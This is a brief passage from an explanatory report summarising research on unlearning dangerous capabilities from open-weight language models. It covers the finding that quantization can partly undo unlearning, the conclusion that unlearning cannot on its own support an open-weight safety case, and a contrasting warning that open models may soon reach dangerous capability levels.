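Proud and Fram also found that saving the weights less precisely, as quantization does, can undo some of the unlearning, so developers should test the exact files they intend to release. Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning a finished model "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today". A safety case is a developer's structured argument that a release is safe. Their experiments used harmless stand-ins for dangerous capabilities and models with at most 8 billion weights, so the results for real dangerous capabilities in the largest models could differ.

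Proud and Fram believe that open-weight models are not yet capable enough for removing dangerous capabilities from their weights to be critical. Casper and colleagues warn that these models could soon cross dangerous thresholds because they closely follow the best closed models.
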